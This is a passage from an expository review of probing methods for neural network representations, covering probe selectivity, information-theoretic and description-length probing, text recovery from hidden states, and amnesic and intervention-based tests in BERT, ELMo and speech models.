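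If two sets of features carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing because the other replaces it, so both seem unimportant. Shen and colleagues therefore also remove sets in pairs. The regression is linear, so it misses nonlinear relations between the features and the representation. It can also measure only the contribution of properties that someone has labeled.

A property that contributes little to the variance may still matter to the network, because later layers can amplify small differences in the representation. Neither kind of probe shows whether they do.

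## Choosing how powerful the probe may be

Even with clean data and good baselines, an experimenter has to choose how powerful a probe to use, and researchers disagree about the right choice. Hewitt and Liang preferred selective probes, which in their experiments meant linear probes and very small MLPs, because they worried that a powerful probe can learn the task on its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) concluded instead that one should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

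### The argument for the best probe

Their argument is about mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Entropy measures the uncertainty in bits. If a word can have any of four equally likely tags, the entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the tag. Write T for a word's tag, S for the sentence and R for the word's representation. The information that R carries about T is

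I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the entropy of the tag for someone who has seen nothing, and H(T | R) is the entropy that remains for someone who has R and can do any calculation with it.

The argument has four premises:

1. Probing aims to estimate I(T;R).
2. The network computes R from S, and no calculation can add information about T, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).
3. No two sentences produce the same R. In principle one could then work back from R to S, so the network has lost nothing and I(T;R) = I(T;S).
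4. A probe's average cross-entropy is never below H(T | R), and the excess measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. H(T) minus the cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on I(T;R).

A better probe gives a tighter lower bound on I(T;R). In the English data, the entropy of the tags was 3.61 bits, and the probe on a multilingual version of BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The representation therefore contains at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A worse probe with a cross-entropy of 0.60 bits would give a valid but looser bound of 3.01 bits. If the aim is to estimate I(T;R), there is no reason to prefer the worse probe.

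The argument also implies that if the network loses no information, a perfect probe would find exactly as much information about parts of speech in BERT's representations as in the sentence itself. The probe would then measure how well English sentences determine parts of speech, which is a fact about English and not about BERT.

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes the property or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A probe can predict the tags of new examples from the representation only if the representation carries information about those tags, so learning the task and finding the information are the same thing.

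Two of the premises, that processing cannot add information and that cross-entropy gives a lower bound, are mathematical facts. Whether a network loses no information depends on the network. The first premise, which matters most, is a choice about what probing is for.

### Objections to control tasks, and the gain over word identity

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs a baseline but object to control tasks. A control task gives each word the same tag everywhere, so it lacks the ambiguity that makes real tagging interesting, and the best solution is a lookup table. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorising words. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise a probe for learning words, which is a large part of learning a language.

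They also disagree about the errors of Hewitt and Liang's MLP, which often mislabeled "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun. They argue that a more accurate probe is less likely overall to misrepresent what the layer contains. This gives the MLP only weak support, because it was barely more accurate than the linear probe on that layer. The objection is sound if the goal is to find out whether tags can be recovered from the layer. But if the goal is to find out whether the network itself distinguishes nouns from verbs, a probe that memorizes each word's tag can mislead however accurate it is.

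Instead of changing the labels, Pimentel and colleagues change the input. A control function c takes the representation and keeps only the identity of the word, without its context. The gain is the information that the full representation has beyond that:

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Since anyone who has R could compute c(R), the true gain cannot be negative. To estimate it, they trained one probe on BERT's representations and another on fastText embeddings, which ignore context, and subtracted the first cross-entropy from the second. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. They did this in eleven languages, for parts of speech and for grammatical relations such as subject and object. These are four of the languages, in bits:

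| Language | Part of speech: BERT cross-entropy | Part of speech: fastText cross-entropy | Part of speech: gain | Grammatical relation: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages for parts of speech, but in all eleven for grammatical relations. Even for grammatical relations, the largest gain, in English, was just 12% of the entropy of the labels. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that tagging single words is a poor test of what a network encodes about sentences, because most words usually have the same tag whatever the sentence.

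In theory, the gain cannot be negative. Some estimates are negative because the probes on BERT fell further short of a perfect probe than the probes on fastText did. So even with the best of 50 MLPs, the bound was too loose to serve as a measurement, at least with the training data available. The positive estimates are also uncertain, because the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing avoids part of this problem by giving both probes the word embedding.

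### Whether hidden states keep the whole text

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences share a representation, reasoning that a vector of real numbers has so many possible values that an exact match is extremely unlikely. This doesn't prove the assumption, because a trained network's vectors aren't random and some of its operations discard information. Normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their spread, which turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1).

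Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the claim for one large class of networks. In a decoder-only transformer, the kind behind GPT-2 and Llama, two different texts almost surely produce different representations at their last token. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights from which training starts. The proof requires that:

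- the vocabulary and the maximum length of a text are finite
- the network's operations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out functions with corners
- the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian
- training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For any two texts, the distance between their representations is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that a random draw has no chance of landing in it. Nikolaou and colleagues show how to choose weights that separate the two texts, which rules out the first case. They then show that a step of gradient descent can change the distribution of weights but cannot concentrate it in that small set. Exceptions occur only when someone builds them deliberately, for instance by giving two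 words identical embeddings.

Computers round numbers, which could give two different texts the same representation, so the researchers also tested for this in practice. They compared the representations of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, in six language models and found no matches. They counted two representations as a match if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart.

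They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text. It needs the model's weights and one layer's representations at every position. In a decoder, the first representation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one produces the observed vector. It then keeps that token fixed and finds the second the same way, and so on. If the vocabulary is a, b and c and the text is "a b", SIPIT finds "a" in at most three trials, then "b" in at most three more, each beginning with "a".

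Trying the whole vocabulary at every position would be slow, so SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 texts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 small without error. This took an average of 28 seconds per text, compared with more than an hour when trying tokens in random order. On a compressed version of Mistral-7B, it tried an average of 0.19% of the vocabulary per token, or about 61 of 32,000 tokens.

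The theorem applies less directly to ordinary probing experiments than its paper's title suggests. BERT computes each word's vector from the words on both sides, so the proof does not cover it, and Pimentel and colleagues' premise remains an assumption for the model they studied. In their example "love is blind", the later words show that "love" is a noun, but a decoder computes the vector for "love" without them. The theorem guarantees that the last vector alone determines the text, but SIPIT uses the vectors at all positions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work.

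### How hard recovery is in practice

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) studies a different way of recovering text from GPT-2 small. For each position, the method adjusts an artificial embedding by gradient descent until the model's last layer produces nearly the observed vector. It then looks up the real tokens closest to that embedding and tests them one by one.

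It recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the longer list of candidates, but the extra steps also helped, since 2,000 steps with the shorter list recovered about 84%.

The failures were mostly common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong one. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover, which is bad for privacy.

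SIPIT, run on 100 of the same texts, recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 30.6 seconds for the more accurate version of the newer method. Where the newer method failed, its search had missed information that was present. The study covers one small model and short English texts, so it doesn't show how the difficulty grows with model size or text length.

### Why speech is a different case

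The proof covers text but not speech. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many pairs of texts. Each pair rules out a set of weights that has probability zero, and the union of finitely many such sets also has probability zero. Sound varies continuously, so there are uncountably many pairs of recordings, and the union of uncountably many such sets can have positive probability.

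Digital recordings store whole numbers, so there are finitely many of any given length. But two recordings sampled 16,000 times a second can differ by a single step in one sample. Rounding may then make their representations equal, even if the representations differ in theory. Different words do not come arbitrarily close to each other in this way.

Speech networks also reduce the number of frames as they process a recording. If a layer averages neighbouring frames, the values 2 and 4 give 3, and so do 1 and 5. More generally, no continuous function from 160 numbers to 80 can give every input a different output. Fewer frames don't always mean fewer numbers, though. Gemma-4-12B turns each frame of 640 samples into 3,840 numbers, so its first step need not lose information.

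For a speech layer, I(T;R) may be smaller than I(T;S), so it makes sense to ask whether the layer still contains information about the speaker. Nikolaou and colleagues call the extension to music and vision models an open problem, and a proof for speech would face similar difficulties.

### Information that a stated kind of probe can use

Every layer of a decoder-only text model contains the same amount of information about the text, because the representations in each layer together determine the whole text. The theorem holds even before training, so an untrained encoder contains as much information about parts of speech as a trained one. Probing that aimed only to measure I(T;R) would therefore reveal little about such models.

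The usual reply is that researchers want to know how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues largely accept this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously. They note that counting a probe's layers is not an adequate measure, since an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate almost any function if the layer is wide enough.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offered a definition. Their motivating example is an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original message does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To anyone else it is useless. They therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes:

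I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

As in conditional probing, H_V(Y | X) is the lowest cross-entropy that the family V can reach when given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. V-information, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), is never negative because every family must include predictors that ignore X. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a layer contains two independent numbers, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The property is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The layer determines the property, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of a and b separates the two cases, and a linear probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, so the V-information for linear probes is 0. A small MLP can extract the full bit. If the next layer computes (a − b)², a linear probe on that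 layer can also extract the full bit.

V-information can therefore rise from one layer to the next, which mutual information cannot. Xu and colleagues say this violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a more careful account, in which the inequality still holds because processing only makes existing information more usable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) likewise calls V-information "observer-relative".

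Researchers can estimate V-information with known precision if the probe family is simple enough. For linear regression with bounded inputs and weights, the error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the data halves it. More flexible families generally need more data to reach the same bound.

On this definition, the two sides of the dispute are measuring different quantities, since Hewitt and Liang ask what a restricted family of probes can extract and Pimentel and colleagues ask what any method could. The right family depends on the claim. Researchers testing whether an attacker could identify the speaker should use the strongest attack they can build. If they are testing whether a weighted sum of a layer's numbers separates speakers, they should use a linear probe, even if an MLP scores higher.

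V-information is defined by the best probe in the family, so it still does not measure how many labelled examples it takes to find that probe.

### Description length

Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count that effort as well. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations of a text, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, Alice can send that label in about −log₂ p bits, so a label that the probe considers likely costs little. Bob needs the same probe to decode the message. In the online code, he trains it himself on the labels he has already received:

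1. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on that block, from the same random seed.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i)

where the sum runs over all later labels y_i, x_i is the representation that belongs to y_i, and each p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks.

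Without a probe, sending labels for 1,000 tokens with four possible labels takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits per label, or 2,000 bits in total. Alice sends the first 100 labels this way, using 200 bits. If a probe on one layer needs an average of 0.5 bits for each of the other 900, the total is 200 + 450 = 650 bits. If a probe on another layer needs an average of 1 bit, the total is 200 + 900 = 1,100 bits. The first layer compresses the labels to about a third of their original length, and the second to a little over half.

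An average hides how the cost changes as the probe learns. Here is one way in which the two totals could come about:

| Block | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 200 bits (2 each) | 200 bits (2 each) |
| Next 400 labels | 200 bits (0.5 each) | 650 bits (1.625 each) |
| Last 500 labels | 250 bits (0.5 each) | 250 bits (0.5 each) |
| Total | 650 bits | 1,100 bits |

By the last block, the probes on the two layers score equally well, but the description length is longer for layer B because its probe needed many more examples to reach that score.

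Voita and Titov also use a second code, the variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels. A weight takes few bits to send if its exact value hardly matters. Training minimises the total number of bits for the weights and labels and removes unneeded units, so the size of the finished probe shows how complicated the rule is.

They tried both codes on ELMo, using MLP probes with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's input embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random control tags than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%). But the online code was much longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173, because the probe needed more examples to memorise them. On ELMo's first layer, the variational code cut the input to the probe's second hidden layer from 1,000 units to 55 for the real tags and 272 for the random ones.

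### Trained and untrained encoders

Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the layers above. The table gives results for the first of those layers, with lengths in kilobits for the online code:

| Property | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, untrained | Length, trained | Length, untrained | Length, embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
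| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Named entity | 95.0% | 93.5% | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |

For parts of speech, accuracy is about two points lower with the untrained encoder than with the trained one, while the code is 53% longer. Voita and Titov take such results as evidence that description length separates trained from untrained encoders better than accuracy does. But when accuracies are near 100%, a small difference between them can mean a large relative difference in errors. The error rate for parts of speech nearly doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%. For named entities, both the error rate and the code length are about 30% higher with the untrained encoder. The relative difference in code length is larger than that in error rate only for types of phrase.

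The better argument for description length is that it depends less on arbitrary choices than accuracy does. Across ten probe settings on the input embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones in eight, but the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten. The ranking of ELMo's first and second layers by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their ranking by code length stayed the same.

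The two codes usually agree, but not always. For coreference in ELMo's second layer, the variational code is slightly shorter for the untrained encoder than for the trained one (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code is shorter for the trained encoder (55 against 65). A study that relies on a small difference should therefore report both code lengths.

### An objection to description length

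Ray Choudhury and Kalra, who found that simple probes separate trained from untrained encoders on most datasets once the repeated test items are gone, also object to description length in principle. Statisticians developed it to choose between kinds of model for one dataset. In probing, there is one kind of model, the probe, and two datasets, the representations from the trained and untrained encoders. For a simple probe with p parameters and n examples, the description length is approximately

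L ≈ −log₂ P(labels | best-fitting probe) + (p/2) log₂ n

The second term is a penalty for the probe's complexity. It depends only on p and n, which are the same for both encoders. Only the first term can differ, and it is an ordinary probe's cross-entropy summed over the data, so description length would add nothing to the comparison.

The formula is an approximation for datasets that are very large relative to the probe, and it doesn't fit Voita and Titov's experiments. Their probe for the control tasks had about two million weights and was trained on 950,000 labels, so the second term alone would come to more than 20 million bits. The online code for the first layer's real tags took only 96,000 bits. Ray Choudhury and Kalra accept that the formula fails for deep networks but treat the probes as simple linear models, though these were not. With the same number of parameters and examples,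 Voita and Titov found that the part of the code describing the probe was several times larger for random tags than for real ones, so the length of that part depends on the data.

The formula leaves out how quickly a probe learns. In the example above, the probes on layers A and B end up with the same cross-entropy and could have the same number of parameters, but one layer needs 450 more bits because its probe learns more slowly. With far more data, those 450 bits would hardly matter.

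The practical part of the objection is stronger. With plenty of labels and a clean test set, a linear probe and an untrained baseline are often enough to tell whether training helped. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their criticism to such cases and say it isn't a general argument against description length. Description length is most useful when labels are scarce or final accuracies are nearly equal.

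### Checking whether rankings hold across probes

Since the right probe depends on the claim, a study that compares layers or networks can report results from at least a linear probe and a tuned MLP, each trained on several amounts of data. If both probes rank the layers in the same order, the choice between them doesn't affect the conclusion. If the rankings differ, the study has to specify which kind of probe its claim is about. A layer that ranks first only with an MLP may contain the property in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

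In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) made this check for networks trained on DNA sequences. GENEB uses linear probes to compare 40 of these networks on 100 tasks, such as recognising the parts of a genome that switch genes on. To see whether using linear probes affected the ranking, Ledneva and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 networks and 13 tasks, using an MLP with 256 hidden units as the probe. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

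The MLP raised the average score by only 0.011 and changed the ranking of the networks only slightly. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.973, where 1 means the same order. The same five networks lead under both probes. The paper describes their positions as identical, but second and third place swap: GENERator-Eukaryote-1.2B leads LucaOne by 0.579 to 0.573 with the linear probe and trails it by 0.595 to 0.600 with the MLP. HyenaDNA gains the most from the MLP, 0.052, and moves from last place to just above GROVER.

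Rankings on single tasks are less reliable. The median correlation between the two probes was 0.855, but the correlation was only 0.391 for one task on promoters, the regions where the reading of a gene begins, and −0.082 for a task on regulatory regions. Ledneva and colleagues attribute the negative value to noise, because the networks scored almost the same on that task.

Regularisation penalises large weights to keep a probe from fitting its training data too closely, and its strength mattered more than the choice between a linear probe and an MLP. Ledneva and colleagues tried five strengths for the linear probe, the strongest 10,000 times the weakest. With all the training data, the network rankings at different strengths had an average correlation of 0.766, and the two least similar rankings had a correlation of 0.436. LucaOne's average score ranged from 0.415 to 0.614 depending on the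 strength. If every network had the strength that suited it best, LucaOne would move from third place to first, ahead of GENERator-Eukaryote-3B at 0.603. Using the same linear probe and settings for every network can therefore favour some of them, and a fairer comparison would tune the penalty separately for each network on validation data.

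## Testing whether the network uses what the probe finds

Even a well-tuned probe can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, a and b, and the next step computes 3a. A probe can read whatever b encodes, but changing b doesn't change the output.

Unused information of this kind may be a by-product of the input. A speech recogniser has to process the voice to get at the words, and its training doesn't force it to discard the voice afterwards. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Whisper tells seven speaking styles apart with about 51% accuracy at the first encoder layer and 83% at the last, compared with 14.3% by chance, although Whisper's task is only to write down the words. The information may also remain in a layer after the point where the network needed it, so nothing later uses it.

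A network may also use only part of the information in a layer. Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, shares its encoder with Whisper. *Beyond Transcription* reports that Qwen2-Audio identified the speaker's gender correctly 87.8% of the time when asked directly, compared with 94.6% for the probe on that encoder.

### Training a network that cannot benefit from the property

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built training sets for natural language inference in which a property could not help with the task. In this task, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

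From a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they extracted the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it cannot help a network choose an answer. They trained one network on these pairs and another on equally many pairs from the full collection, where tense does vary. Then they froze both networks and trained an MLP probe on each to tell past from present in new sentences. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of their four designs, an LSTM that reads in both directions and averages its states:

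| Property | Property varies in the network's training | Property is constant in the network's training | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 50 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 50 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 50 |

In all four designs, the two scores differed by less than three points. The probe's score is therefore almost the same whether or not the network had any reason to learn the property. (The automatic labels for tense agreed with the probing dataset's own labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped into the constant set.)

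Most of the information came from the word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings and used the full collection, probing accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. With random embeddings, the constant and varied training sets still gave nearly equal scores, at 63.1% and 63.8%.

In an artificial version of the task, the network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant detail.

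These experiments show that a probing score is poor evidence of use. They don't show whether the network that saw varied tenses used them.

### Amnesic probing

To find out what a finished network uses, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from its representations and measure how much worse it does its own job. They studied how BERT predicts words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), makes up the first three of these steps:

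1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Subtract from each representation the part that lies along the probe's direction. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, then h becomes h′ = h − (w · h)w.
3. Train a new linear probe on the results and remove its direction too. Continue until a new probe scores no more than one point above the majority baseline.
4. Pass the cleaned representations to the rest of the network and measure its accuracy.

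If h is (1, 2) and w is (0, 1), then w · h is 2 and h′ is (1, 0). This probe relied only on the second number, which is now zero for every input. One round of removal is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property along another direction. A probe with several labels has one direction per label, so with 12 tags, each round removes up to 12 directions.

Any large change to a representation can lower word-prediction accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second control, they attached the correct labels for the removed property to the cleaned representations and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can explain the drop. But retraining alone may recover some accuracy, so a stricter control would also retrain with random labels.

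In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right about 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
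| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The result for 12 tags is the clearest. Removing them lowers accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowers it by less than five, and adding the correct labels back restores accuracy to 97.3%. For grammatical relations, random removal does almost as much damage as removing the relations themselves, so the result is little evidence about whether the network uses them.

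Accuracy fell mostly on function words. When BERT had to guess hidden words from context, removing the 12 tags lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In one sentence, after the removal, it predicted "rotate" instead of "and". We would expect this pattern if BERT used parts of speech, because only a handful of words are determiners, while thousands are nouns.

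Elazar and colleagues report that probe accuracy does not correlate with the damage. They print the rank correlation as 8.5, but correlations lie between −1 and 1, and recomputing it from their figures gives −0.09. However, raw damage depends heavily on how many directions INLP removed. Subtracting the damage from removing random directions raises the correlation to about 0.58. With only six properties, neither value is distinguishable from zero. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that decodable information can go unused, because a probe finds them easily and removing them does no harm.

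Even that result applies only to what happens after the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers, its guesses of hidden words got somewhat worse. BERT had probably finished using the boundaries by the last layer.

### Removing more or less than the property

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that the direction a probe learns may not be the direction that encodes the property. Suppose the first number in a representation encodes a person's profession and the second encodes gender. The network predicts the profession from the sign of the first number and ignores the second. If gender and profession are correlated in the probe's training data, a probe for gender may use both numbers and learn the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8).

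| Representation | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| (1, −2) | (1, 0) | (1.6, −1.2) |

The two people have the same profession but different genders. Removing the slanted direction flips the sign of the first number for one of them, so the network now gets that person's profession wrong. Its accuracy falls even though it didn't use gender before the removal, and its answer now depends on gender.

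Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the second number alone predicts gender perfectly. Their proof concerns max-margin probes, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. If the correlated number separates the examples closest to the boundary, giving it some weight widens the gap.

They then tested INLP on networks that did not use the property. The task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions. They trained the classifier on examples in which negation did not vary, so that it would ignore negation. INLP nevertheless reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used to remove negation. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

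An attempt to remove a property can also leave it in the network. Kumar and colleagues tried adversarial training, which adjusts a network so that a probe on it does badly. On two sets of Twitter messages, the resulting classifiers relied on the author's gender or race about as much as ordinary classifiers did.

Removing random directions does not answer this objection, because random directions are unlikely to align with the correlated features. Returning the correct labels answers it only in part, because a label also carries information about whatever correlates with it. If negation and contradiction are either both present or both absent in 90% of examples, a classifier with only the negation label can still be right 90% of the time.

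Two other controls work better. One is to apply the same removal to a network known to ignore the property, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, and to count only the damage beyond that network's loss in accuracy. The other is to fit the removal on data in which the property and the task's answer are independent. In the contradiction experiment, accuracy fell to chance in every condition except this one.

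Neither control is easy to apply to parts of speech in BERT. Nobody has a copy of BERT that is known to predict words without using their part of speech, and a word's part-of-speech tag always correlates with the word itself. Elazar and colleagues' result therefore supports the slightly weaker claim that BERT uses parts of speech or something closely tied to them, such as how common a word is.

Speech models have a similar problem. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, found that they could not remove all linearly decodable speaker information from HuBERT without making speech sounds harder to recognise. If removing it all from a speech recogniser made the transcripts worse, the reason could be the loss of information about speech sounds.

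### Repeating the part-of-speech test with less damage

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test on BERT. Besides INLP, they used two methods that remove at most one direction per tag. For each tag, mean projection finds the direction between the tag's average representation and the average of all the others, then removes all these directions at once. LEACE removes directions using a formula that guarantees that linear probes fail on the data used to fit it.

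The table shows word accuracy after removal, from 94.1% at the start:

| Method | 45 tags | Random control | 12 tags | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 14.6 | 4.9 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 65.4 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 71.0 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

INLP did not reproduce the original result for 45 tags. It needed to remove 765 directions this time, and removing that many at random did more damage than removing the tags. With the other two methods, removing the tags did clearly more damage than random removal for both tag sets. These results still support the finding that BERT uses parts of speech, but the size of the effect depends on the method. For 12 tags, the loss was between 4 and 7 points, compared with 32 in the original study.

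The figures come from a single run, and the random control is now fairly weak. Tags differ along directions in which the representations vary a lot, while 45 random directions out of 768 contain only about 6% of the variation on average. Applying mean projection to randomly assigned tags would be a stricter control.

### Single neurons

The same question arises for the individual numbers in a representation, which researchers call neurons. Many studies rank neurons by how much they help a probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, asked whether the top-ranked neurons are the ones the network uses.

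They compared three ways of ranking neurons in multilingual BERT. The first uses the weights of a linear probe. The second repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves a probe based on Gaussian distributions. The third, Probeless, needs no probe and ranks neurons by how much their average value differs between labels, such as past and present tense.

They then shifted the top neurons from one label's average towards the other's and checked BERT's output. A good intervention on tense turns "makes" into "made", changing the tense but not the verb. The table shows how often this happened at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping, and how many neurons it took:

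| Property and layer | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60 neurons) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for probing with small sets of neurons, but it usually did worst in the intervention test. Probeless was usually behind in probing, yet it often changed the output more and with fewer neurons. Part of its advantage comes from the test itself, which shifts each neuron by the difference between the two averages, the same difference Probeless uses to rank neurons. This doesn't explain why the linear ranking usually beats the Gaussian one.

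The rankings overlap more than chance would predict, so probes find some of the neurons that matter. The result also depends on how one intervenes. Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 made 49% of BERT's predictions wrong, with the intended change of gender accounting for 37 percentage points. Setting 50 neurons to zero produced only 1% errors, none of them the intended kind. A researcher who only set neurons to zero could easily have concluded that BERT doesn't use them.

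### Newer language and speech models

Tests on newer models mostly use other interventions, so they check the older conclusions without repeating the experiments exactly.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a linear probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe also mattered most to the model's output. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. As with single neurons, the features the probe uses only partly overlap with those the model uses.

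A model can also use a decodable property in an unexpected way. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies a direction in a small language model that separates repeated names from new ones and tests whether this direction causes the model's errors on repeated names. Removing it made the errors worse, while removing random directions changed little.

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) tested the speech models Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec2. Linear probes identified the speaker's sex with a macro-F1 of 0.92 to 0.94. The researchers added a direction that made the probe classify recordings of men as recordings of women, rather than removing the information about sex.

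| | Whisper | wav2vec2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as female at the next layer | 5.5% → 99.9% | 8.1% → 99.9% |
| Classified as female at the last encoder layer | 5.1% → 96.5% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Change in word error rate, in percentage points | −0.24 (from 12.81) | +0.12 (from 36.76) |

In wav2vec2, later layers undid the change, so the nearly constant error rate is weak evidence about whether the recogniser uses the speaker's sex. The Whisper result is more informative, because the change lasted to the end of the encoder and still had almost no effect on the error rate. But Bourrel and colleagues didn't systematically compare their directions with random ones, and the error rate can stay steady when new errors cancel out corrected ones.

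The older finding that decoding a property doesn't show that the network uses it therefore holds for current models. There is much less evidence about which properties speech recognisers use than about which ones BERT uses.

### From outcomes to claims

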